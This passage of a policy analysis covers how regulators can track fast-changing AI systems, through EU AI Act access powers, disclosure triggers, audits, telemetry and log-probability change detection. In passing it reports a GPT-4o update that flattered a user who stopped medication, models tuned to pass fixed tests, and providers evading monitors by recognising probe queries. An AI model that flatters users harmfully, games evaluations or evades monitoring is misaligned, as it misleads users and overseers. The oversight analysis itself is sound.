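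Evaluators can get much deeper access than customers do. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may include source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may inspect and alter the system's state while they use it. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed and require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

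With this access, the AI Office could compare the weights in service with those the safety report covers, which Abraham and Bucknall found impossible from outside. It could also run an old version alongside its successor to see whether an update had caused a problem. Both checks depend on the provider still having the old weights, and neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation sets a retention period. An early request for access would help, since the Commission's decision must specify the components and the time limit, and could name the exact snapshots.

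The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, either from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel, without a new selection procedure each time. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Independent testers often work for the companies they test, so this could rule out some of the people who know the models best.

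Some campaigners worry that the Commission will request information but take no further action. Uuk reported that three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in late 2026. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission's information requests to lead, where necessary, to evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

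### Italy's action against ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has used both a quick order and a slow penalty against ChatGPT. A bug that exposed users' chat titles came to light on 20 March 2023. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there.

The Garante could act in ten days because most of its objections did not depend on measuring a model. It said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. Only one objection, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, concerned the model's output. By contrast, the Canadian regulators' laboratory tests alone took six months.

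OpenAI could not have avoided the Italian order by switching models, because the order covered the processing of data, whichever model did it. On 11 April the Garante said it would lift the block if OpenAI published a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offered ways to correct or delete false information, and asked users about their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. These changes were all to the service around the model, so they could carry over to later versions of ChatGPT.

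The penalty took much longer. The Garante sent OpenAI its formal accusations in January 2024 and announced a €15 million fine that December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent, and had no age check. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 from ChatGPT five months before the fine, but the findings concerned the company's conduct rather than the model's capabilities.

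OpenAI opened a European base in Ireland during the Garante's investigation, which made the Irish regulator responsible for it under the GDPR. The Garante kept the case about completed violations and sent its file to Ireland so that the Irish regulator could pursue any that were continuing. If a violation continues after a company moves its base, the first regulator has to hand over its evidence, and the new one has to establish the current facts again.

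OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, three years after the breach. A case about past conduct can last through several generations of models and still fail in court. The 2023 order, based on a provisional view of the facts, led to changes in the service within a month.

### Fines for past conduct and orders about one model

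The AI Act gives the Commission similar choices. It can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has five years to impose the fine, counted from the day of the conduct, or from the day the conduct ended if it was continuous or repeated. OpenAI's models typically last about 18 months, so a company that broke the rules when it released such a model could still be fined up to about three and a half years after shutting it down.

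The Commission can also extend that time by requesting information or access to a model, which restarts the five-year period. If the Commission has not imposed a fine, the period ends after ten years at the latest, not counting any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. Any August requests that were part of an investigation into particular conduct would have restarted the period for that conduct, which would then run to August 2031. The company's records may not last that long. After a decade, the Commission might still be able to impose a fine but have only documents to prove its case.

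Orders aimed at a model depend more on timing. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall "the model". If the provider has already replaced that model, withdrawing it does not protect users who have moved to the successor, and regulators may need separate evidence of a similar fault there. Whether an order covers the newer version could depend on how the company made it. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so an order might cover a later snapshot of the model it names. A successor trained separately would probably need a new finding. No court has yet ruled on either situation.

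Regulators can reduce this problem by acting quickly. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight. The full procedure is slower. A company must have at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings and can ask for more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release a new model about every nine days, so the models on sale would probably change during even the shortest reply period.

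A remedy can also outlast the model that prompted it if it is worded to cover later releases. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties or to reduce a risk, and it can make a provider's own commitments binding. Unlike a commitment to repair one model, a commitment to run a certain test before every release would apply to each successor, and the Commission could check it from records that the company creates each time.

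The Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks a binding commitment, the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. An update could change the risks that much, but the Commission would have to learn of the update and its effect on the risks before it could act.

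## Filings made each time a system changes

A quarterly report on a system that changes every 28 days on average is current only about 30% of the time. Several researchers therefore want companies to file a report whenever the system changes, either instead of or in addition to reporting on fixed dates. Under this approach, known as continuous disclosure, a test determines whether a change requires a filing. If it does, the company sends a short filing that updates a standing record, and the record states which version it now describes.

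*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes such a record for the AI systems that US government agencies use. The agencies' 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". An agency would keep a dossier for each system it relies on to make rules or decide cases, covering the system's role, data, measured performance for different groups of people, and monitoring plan. A change log in the dossier would record each retraining, each new data source and the reasons for it. Most changes would require only a log entry. If a change significantly affected outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the people concerned, the agency would also have to give notice and explain the effect it expected. Caputo rejects requiring full procedure for every minor adjustment because it would freeze the use of AI.

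How much such filings reduce the lag depends on their deadline. If changes come at random, on average every u days, and the deadline is D days, the record is current with probability exp(−D/u). For a system that changes every 28 days on average, a three-day deadline keeps the record current 90% of the time. If the company instead filed a report every 28 days, and each took three days to arrive, it would send about as many documents (13 a year), but the record would be current only 57% of the time. A 14-day deadline for filings made at each change would remove most of this advantage, because the record would then be current 61% of the time.

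These figures are based on the company filing after every change. If the test for which changes require a filing exempts some of them, the record goes out of date without anyone outside the company knowing, so most of the argument is about that test.

### Three measurable triggers

Existing laws mostly use words such as "material" or "substantial" and leave companies to interpret them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each leading to a different duty, based on what a change does or which part of the system it affects.

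The capability trigger applies when a change moves the system's benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters how it responds to a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full evaluation that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires.

The drift trigger applies when the system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a calibrated amount, for example by shifting in meaning or following a required format less reliably. The provider would then have to update its documentation.

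Under the component trigger, the provider would log any change to a listed part of the system around the model and disclose it within a fixed period, whatever its effect. The listed parts are the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, the computing power used for each answer, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as examples. They do not settle which behaviours matter or how to calibrate the drift test. They expect companies to contest the numbers, because fixed thresholds raise costs and reduce the freedom that silent updates give them.

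### The triggers applied to three invented updates

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on one large model, and a regulator has adopted the three triggers with the following invented thresholds. The capability trigger applies when the chatbot's score on a 100-point benchmark moves by 5 points, or when the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that it refuses moves by 2 percentage points. The drift trigger applies when more than 10% of its answers to 10,000 fixed prompts change, after allowing for normal variation between runs. The company must log any change to a listed component within five days.

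| Invented update | Test results | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same alias | Score rises from 71 to 78; refusals stay at 97%; 14% of answers change | Met | Met | Not met |
| System prompt rewritten to sound warmer | Score stays the same; refusals fall from 97% to 93%; 12% of answers change | Met | Met | Met |
| Router sends short questions to a smaller model at busy times | Nothing changes at night; at noon the score falls 6 points and 20% of answers change | Met only at noon | Met only at noon | Met |

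The new weights require a full re-evaluation and new documentation but no log entry, because the list of components doesn't include weights. If the score had risen by only 2 points and 6% of the answers had changed, none of the triggers would have applied, and the regulator's record would have listed the wrong weights. Adding weights to the list would close this gap but would require one log entry per update.

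The rewritten system prompt involves no training, and California's law would probably not require a report on it. Here it leads to a full re-evaluation because the chatbot now agrees to more harmful requests. Tests can also miss such a change. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. When one user described stopping their medication, the model replied "I am so proud of you". A model could become more flattering while keeping the same benchmark score and refusal rate. The drift trigger would be more likely to catch this, but only if the fixed prompts included conversations like that one.

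For the routing change, the result depends on when the company runs its tests, because at night every prompt still goes to the large model. A regulator would have to require tests at different times of day that pass through the same router as customers' requests. It would also have to decide whether a fall in ability should count as a change in capability. Read literally, the capability trigger covers a shift in either direction, so the company would have to run a full safety evaluation of a system that had become weaker. That makes sense if the smaller model also refuses harmful requests less reliably, but otherwise the work is probably wasted.

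Thresholds can also miss gradual change if a company compares each version only with the one before. Five updates that each add 4 points would add 20 in total without meeting the 5-point trigger. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed version would catch this at the second update.

Companies could also tune their models to the fixed tests while behaviour the tests don't cover drifts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith, because most providers' contracts restrict benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

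### A decision tree for internal models

Delaney and colleagues combine quarterly reports with updates between them. In their April 2026 guide, which covers models that a company uses internally, they ask the company to answer three questions.

The company first asks whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released to the public. The risk can be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out, such as training it to reason in a form that people cannot read. If the risk is no higher, the company need only do what the law already requires.

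The company then asks whether its previous safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, still holds. The argument depends on whether the model or a rogue employee has the means, motive, and opportunity to cause harm. If the risk from any of these three factors has increased, or a serious unforeseen incident has occurred, the company sends the regulator an update within 14 days. The update is comprehensive if the old argument has largely failed, and covers only the changed factors if it has partly failed.

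Finally, if three months have passed since the last report, the company files a quarterly one, which may closely resemble the one before it. Delaney and colleagues keep this report as a backstop because many small changes can add up to a large one, as in Kwon and Casper's example of a model that a company retrains a little every day.

With the tree, the regulator could have learned about Anthropic's Mythos Preview sooner. If the 14 days had started with the first internal use, on 24 February 2026, a full report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Under a quarterly schedule alone, the regulator might have received nothing until late May.

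The tree leads to far fewer filings than the component trigger. Adding a single tool, fixing a bug in a tool or rewriting a system prompt does not by itself bring a system into scope, though the company may mention it in the next quarterly report. Exempting these changes is easier to justify for a model that only employees use than for a public chatbot, where a new prompt reaches millions of people at once. But a new tool can give a model access to systems it could not reach before, which is the "opportunity" that the safety case is supposed to cover.

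The company still judges whether its own argument has failed. Delaney and colleagues try to make that judgement easier to challenge by asking companies to include in each report the strongest arguments against its conclusions and to explain why any recommended evidence is missing. They also let companies cite recent evaluations that remain valid, so that companies need not repeat months of testing for a targeted update.

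### Audits that end when the model changes

Facchini argues that an organisation using a rented model cannot rely on a single certification and should audit its system again whenever the provider changes the model. A retirement notice, an announcement that requests will go to another model, or a changed fingerprint should trigger a new audit rather than be left to the IT department. The organisation should also record which model answered each request and keep the audit's prompts and scoring rules, so that a later auditor can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test.

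This puts the burden on the customer, who may not hear of a change and, as Kim's study of retired models suggests, may not act on an announcement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes certificates that name the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which customers reach the model, and that define the material changes requiring a new evaluation. Auditors would also check claims more often when their subjects change faster. Unlike a certificate that simply lasts a year, this kind would give a bank or regulator conditions to compare with the system in service, at least where the provider's identifiers allow this.

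### How many filings regulators would receive

The strain on regulators depends heavily on which updates need a full assessment. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* examines 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI recorded between October 2023 and January 2025. The article is on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but gives its authors' own views. It judges that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk by adding features, improving abilities or extending a model to new platforms. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

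The proposal would require a comprehensive risk assessment for updates of the first kind and a simplified one or none for minor performance improvements and developer tools, and it would encourage safety updates. In the paper's own sample, this would mean nearly 90 comprehensive assessments in 16 months, or about one per company each month. A regulator would receive about 65 a year from these five companies. Exempting safety updates would barely reduce the total, because there were only about seven.

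The figure is high partly because the rule sorts updates by type. Under the rule, launching the Gemini app on iPhones requires a comprehensive assessment, even if the underlying model is the same. Sorting by type lets a company know before release which rule applies and lets outsiders check the classification. But a routine-looking update can change behaviour for the worse, as the GPT-4o case shows, and a rule based on type might exempt it as a minor improvement. The triggers Abraham and Bucknall propose are based on an update's measured effect, so they are better at catching such an update, but the company has to run the tests first.

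A log entry takes much less of a regulator's time than an assessment, because nobody has to read it on arrival. An official investigating a complaint could look up what changed in the week before it. The 143 published updates amount to fewer than two per company each month. A full log would be much longer, because companies publish few of their changes to prompts and filters. The main risk is that officials treat every entry as something they must review, which would put the entries in the same queue as everything else.

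### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the United States have long worked under a rule of this kind. They must report significant events on Form 8-K within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require a filing. Others require one only if they are material. Courts consider an event material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Since 2023, material cybersecurity incidents have had their own item on the form. For these, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay.

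Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, collected every AI-related 8-K from November 2022 to 18 September 2025, a total of 7,856 filings by 1,741 companies. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals, contracts for computing power, partnerships and financial results, and few mentioned safety. A language model classified 4,952 filings as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Companies submitted most of the filings under a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests that they did not know where AI events belonged or when they had to report them.

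The largest technology companies hardly appear in the data. Amazon made 14 filings in almost three years, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Google's parent company 9.

Annual reports also contained a lot of boilerplate. More than half of the 500 largest American companies mentioned AI as a risk in their 2024 reports, but Strauss and colleagues cite research that found only superficial warnings in the reports of Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, repeatedly wrote to companies asking for specifics.

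This is weaker evidence against event-triggered filings than it may seem. The form had no item for AI incidents, so companies had no obvious place to report them, and the materiality test concerns investors' money. Strauss and colleagues think the 2023 cybersecurity item worked much better, producing more timely and comparable reports, partly because of earlier SEC guidance and strong enforcement. The comparison suggests that companies report bad news only when the form names that type of event and they have some fear of penalties.

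The proposed AI item would work in the same way, but a company would file only if a model's change or failure had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of a rented model on which a product depends. Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 might have qualified for a company that had built its main product on the model. An update that made a chatbot slightly more willing to discuss weapons probably would not qualify, because it might have no effect on earnings.

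When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and not subject to these rules. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it must now file 8-Ks (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI was still private when Primack (2026) reported Anthropic's plans on 26 October in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, so it did not have to file an 8-K telling investors about the Hugging Face incident that July.

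The filing rules for investors also leave the first judgement to the company. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, provides some direct evidence of how developers handle such judgements. One developer had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. A later version contained a weaker, discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the developer did not mention the difference in its change log or announcement. In another case, the company wrote in the log that it was "adjusting" how often it would update the document, without saying whether updates would be more or less frequent. Anyone can compare published policies line by line, but a company's account of a change to its model's weights is much harder to check.

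### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A regulator can agree to the test before the change happens. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for AI medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit with their applications to sell a device. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* summarises the FDA's August 2025 guidance, under which a plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under the guidance, which is not binding, the manufacturer should record any modification that fails its acceptance criteria and leave it out of the product.

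*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The manufacturer retrained it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before releasing the new version, the manufacturer also had to show that it was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

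Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. That count probably understates manufacturers' interest, because they had only draft guidance for most of the year. The FDA issued the first final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 4 December 2024.

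The plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes as a serious limit for innovative AI. They do not permit new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A device built on a rented chatbot model would be hard to fit into a plan, because the provider might replace the model before the manufacturer had tested the replacement. The FDA is considering other approaches to generative AI, and its 2026 discussion paper suggests retesting modified devices on benchmarks, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

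Agreeing in advance on what counts as a failure is even harder for a general-purpose model. The FDA and Fibresolve's manufacturer can do it because Fibresolve has one job and two main numerical targets. OpenAI or Google could commit to limits on specific risks, such as help with biological weapons, but no short list of targets covers everything people do with a chatbot. The EU's AI Act already allows providers of high-risk systems to define later changes in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

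Even when these plans work, they don't shorten the information lag on their own. The FDA knows the range within which a device may have changed, but the manufacturer can update it without a new application, so the agency may not know which version a hospital is using today. If the manufacturer also had to send a notice naming each new version, the FDA would know both the permitted range and the current version. The notice could be short because the FDA would already have approved the tests for each update.

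### Whether filings would delay releases

Companies might respond to more filing duties by releasing models later, or not at all, in places that impose them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

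The researchers identified 68 cases and attributed 56 (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The researchers call the attribution tentative because they relied on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulators for a product that was not ready.

The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). One of them, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers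 should consider delays in access when they design AI rules.

The delays rarely affected the most capable models. The UK never waited for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but programmers there could use the model through the API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either place.

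These figures provide little direct evidence about the burden of filings. A company that lacks a legal basis for its training data cannot fix that by filing a form, and may have to retrain the model or stay out of the market. But the EU and the UK had different rates of delay despite broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, a vague filing trigger could delay releases more than a strict one, because a company that can't tell whether an update requires a filing may hold it back until a lawyer decides.

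Under the EU's Code of Practice, a slow update to the Model Report can delay the release of a deliberate change. A log entry due five days after the change would not delay its release, and would let a company fix a fault immediately and tell the regulator afterwards.

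## Automated reporting and outside measurement

Even a short filing made at each change has to wait until somebody notices the change, judges it and writes it up. Automated data can remove some of that delay. A company's software can automatically collect and send data about its running systems, known as telemetry. Telemetry can cover filters, routing and internal models that customers never see, although no AI law in the EU, California or New York requires developers to send it to regulators. Outsiders can also query the public service at regular intervals and watch for shifts in its answers. This method covers only what customers can reach, but it works without the company's cooperation.

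### What a company's systems could send

A workable automated reporting stream would include a version identifier in every model response, a signed log of deployments, incident counts, and the results of tests that the company reruns after each change.

The identifier would have to cover the whole deployed system. If the company computed one code from the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules together, a change to any of them would change the code. A user who complained about an answer could attach the code, and an official would know which configuration had produced the answer. The regulator could also calculate version age directly by counting the codes that had appeared since the last full assessment, instead of estimating it from release dates.

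The log would record when each configuration went into service, which parts had changed, and what share of users received it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes a way to make records of AI agents' actions hard to rewrite, and the same method would suit deployment records. Software puts each record into a fixed format, computes a hash from it, and deposits the hash with an outside service that timestamps it. Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the hash and compare it with the deposited one to check for changes. The format must be fixed because reordering an entry's fields would change its hash. Each entry also includes a sequence number and the previous entry's hash, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap.

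The time stamp shows only that a record existed by a certain moment. A company could make a change in March and log it in April, so a regulator would need to require companies to log changes within, say, an hour. The design is also untested, since the paper reports no trials.

An official could use the log to find out what was running on a given day and what had changed shortly before an incident. For example, an official investigating the complaints about Claude Code in April 2026 would have found dated entries for the change that contained the bug and for the two other changes affecting users at the time, and could have left the diagnosis to the engineers.

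*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on how to regulate the most capable models, argues that pooling incident reports from developers and users narrows the gap between what companies know and what governments know. But incident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of use. If a chatbot had 40 incidents in May and 60 in June while its traffic doubled, its incident rate would have fallen by a quarter.

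The count also depends on what the company treats as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, which a company might leave out. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), EU enforcement already has a similar problem, because the AI Office judges companies partly by the companies' own criteria for what is safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Until companies share a definition, a regulator could use the counts to follow one company over time but not to rank several. Even one company's count can rise for a good reason, such as a new monitor that catches incidents the old one missed.

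Other signals are easier to count because they need less judgement. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) lists some that companies can monitor for their own purposes, including how often a system refuses requests, how often its safety filters trigger, and how often its document search fails.

The rerun tests would show whether a change had altered the behaviour they measure. If the company sent each result with the configuration's code, an official could match a shift in the results to an entry in the log. The regulator could supply and rotate some of the prompts, as Abraham and Bucknall suggest.

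The fields are more useful together. Suppose a company's log records a new filter at 10 a.m., and by noon the share of harmful requests the chatbot refuses has fallen from 97% to 93%. This could be because different people were using the chatbot that day. But if the rerun tests, which always use the same prompts, show a similar fall, the filter becomes the likely cause, and an official could ask about it that afternoon.

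### Log-probability tracking

Outsiders can detect many changes to a model at almost no cost. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it picks each one after assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some providers also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log probabilities. Further training or compression typically alters all of a model's weights, so these numbers shift even when the reply looks the same.

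Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitoring method on this fact. It works as follows:

1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this every hour. The numbers fluctuate even if the model stays the same, because the provider handles requests in changing batches and on different machines.
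3. For each token, average the log probability over the latest 24 readings and over the 24 readings before those.
4. Take the size of the difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Flag a change if the result is above 1.0 and is also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

In step 4, S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i. For example, if three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.8 and −3.0 on Monday, and −0.9, −1.2 and −5.3 on Tuesday, the differences are 0.4, 0.6 and 2.3, so S is 1.1. This means the probabilities typically changed by a factor of about three.

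The strict threshold in step 5 limits false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) and made about 4,500 comparisons a day. At the 5% significance level common in research, chance alone would have produced more than 200 alarms daily.

The researchers queried the 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven of the providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was highest at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, at 2.2 a year. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

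Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model publishes a fixed file, but the hosting company decides how to run it, so the service can still change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

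### Accuracy and cost

No provider confirmed a change, so the researchers couldn't measure the method's accuracy on live services. They measured it on five small downloadable models instead. They made 58 altered versions of each model by training it on a few more conversations, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. Then they compared their method with two others: asking the model algebra questions from a standard benchmark, and comparing whole replies to a set of prompts.

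The table gives each method's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the method scores an altered model higher than the unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Material per sample | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One letter, one token in reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |
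| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing replies | 25 prompts, 50 tokens in each reply | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking has a small lead over the algebra questions, and the margins of error overlap. Its advantage in detecting small changes is much clearer. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be deleted and comparing replies needed half. It is also over a thousand times cheaper than comparing replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking all 189 endpoints for a year would cost about $26.

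All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of further training that changes the weights far less than ordinary training does. The laboratory models were also far smaller than those of the leading developers, so the accuracy figures may not hold for the largest systems.

### What an alert can show

An alert shows that something changed but not whether the change is harmful. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish a new model from new hardware, a compressed copy or a rewritten system prompt. Some of their alerts probably reflected trivial changes. At one endpoint the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests that the host had altered the software that converts tokens into text. They describe the method as a cheap alarm that can prompt a fuller investigation. A regulator would still have to run safety tests to learn whether the change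 was harmful.

The size of the shift doesn't measure harm either. New graphics processors might change every probability slightly without affecting anyone, and brief training that weakened a model's safeguards might change them no more than that.

The alert does show when the change happened. Facchini's two audits of GPT-4.1 could not show when in the year between them its behaviour changed. GPT-4.1 returns log probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues were recording them in August 2025. If the recordings had continued, they could have narrowed the date of the change from a one-year window to about a day, provided that the change was large enough to cross the threshold.

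The method would not have caught the Claude Code bug, which did not affect the model behind the API. Three times in 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Testing xAI's API would probably not have revealed the changes, because the altered prompts were in the version on X. The method would also miss a provider shortening its answers at busy times if this did not affect the first token.

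Providers can block the method, intentionally or not. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made the one-token query impossible there, though it still worked through OpenAI's own API. A provider might also recognise the query and keep giving it the old answer. The AI Office could make this harder during a formal evaluation by having the provider switch off logging of the Office's queries.

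*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's replies, not log probabilities. It looks for prompts to which a model has two equally likely first tokens. The model is set to choose the most likely token almost every time, so its replies to such a prompt vary between the two. A slight change in the model makes one token more likely, and that token then starts to dominate the replies. The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the endpoints they tried. Their method matched the accuracy of the best methods that use log probabilities and cut costs thirtyfold compared with existing methods.

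Officials can check outside measurements and company telemetry against each other. If an outside tracker flagged a change on 3 May and the company's deployment log had no entry for that week, an official could ask the company about that specific discrepancy. Without the log, the official could make only a general inquiry, and two of the four hosts that Chauvin and colleagues approached declined to answer such inquiries.

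### Nuclear plants, power stations and social media

Regulators in other fields already receive automated data, and their experience shows whether faster data leads to faster action.

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission struggled to learn the reactor's condition by telephone. Since 1991 the commission has required plants to have an emergency data link. The operator must switch it on within an hour of declaring an emergency of class "alert" or higher, "alert" being the second-lowest of four classes. The plant's computers then send the commission readings on the core, the cooling system, the containment building, radiation and the weather every 15 to 60 seconds.

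The link gives officials nearly current readings, but the operator runs the reactor, and state and local authorities decide whether to evacuate people. The operator must notify those authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, so they can act without waiting for the link. Nobody knows whether the link would speed up the response to a disaster, because no American plant has declared a general emergency, the highest class, since the rule took effect. The data also start to flow only after the operator has judged that there is an emergency, just as most AI incident reports depend on a company first judging that an incident has occurred.

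Under the nuclear rule, a plant must tell the commission within 30 days about hardware or software changes that affect its readings, and must give at least 30 days' warning before changing the transmission format. The same duty would suit AI developers that redefine "incident" or replace their tests, because officials might otherwise mistake a new definition for an improvement in safety.

Under the US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, instruments in the chimneys of large fossil-fuel power plants sample the gases at least every 15 minutes, and software converts the samples into hourly figures. Plant owners send these figures to the Environmental Protection Agency once a quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end. A reading from the first hour of January can therefore be four months old when the agency receives it.

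This delay does little harm because the legal limit applies to a whole year. The agency compares each plant's annual emissions with the allowances it holds, and a plant that falls short pays a fixed penalty per excess ton and gives up future allowances. In its progress reports, the agency gives compliance rates at or near 100%. The hourly data made the penalty almost certain and let plant managers cut emissions or buy allowances before the year ended, though they did not make officials act sooner.

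The programme also discourages gaps in the data. If an instrument fails, the owner has to fill in the missing hours with substitute figures, which become less favourable the longer the outage lasts and the less reliable the instrument has been. A regulator could treat missing AI data similarly, for example by counting a configuration with no test results as having failed the tests. A company would then have a reason to keep its reporting software working.

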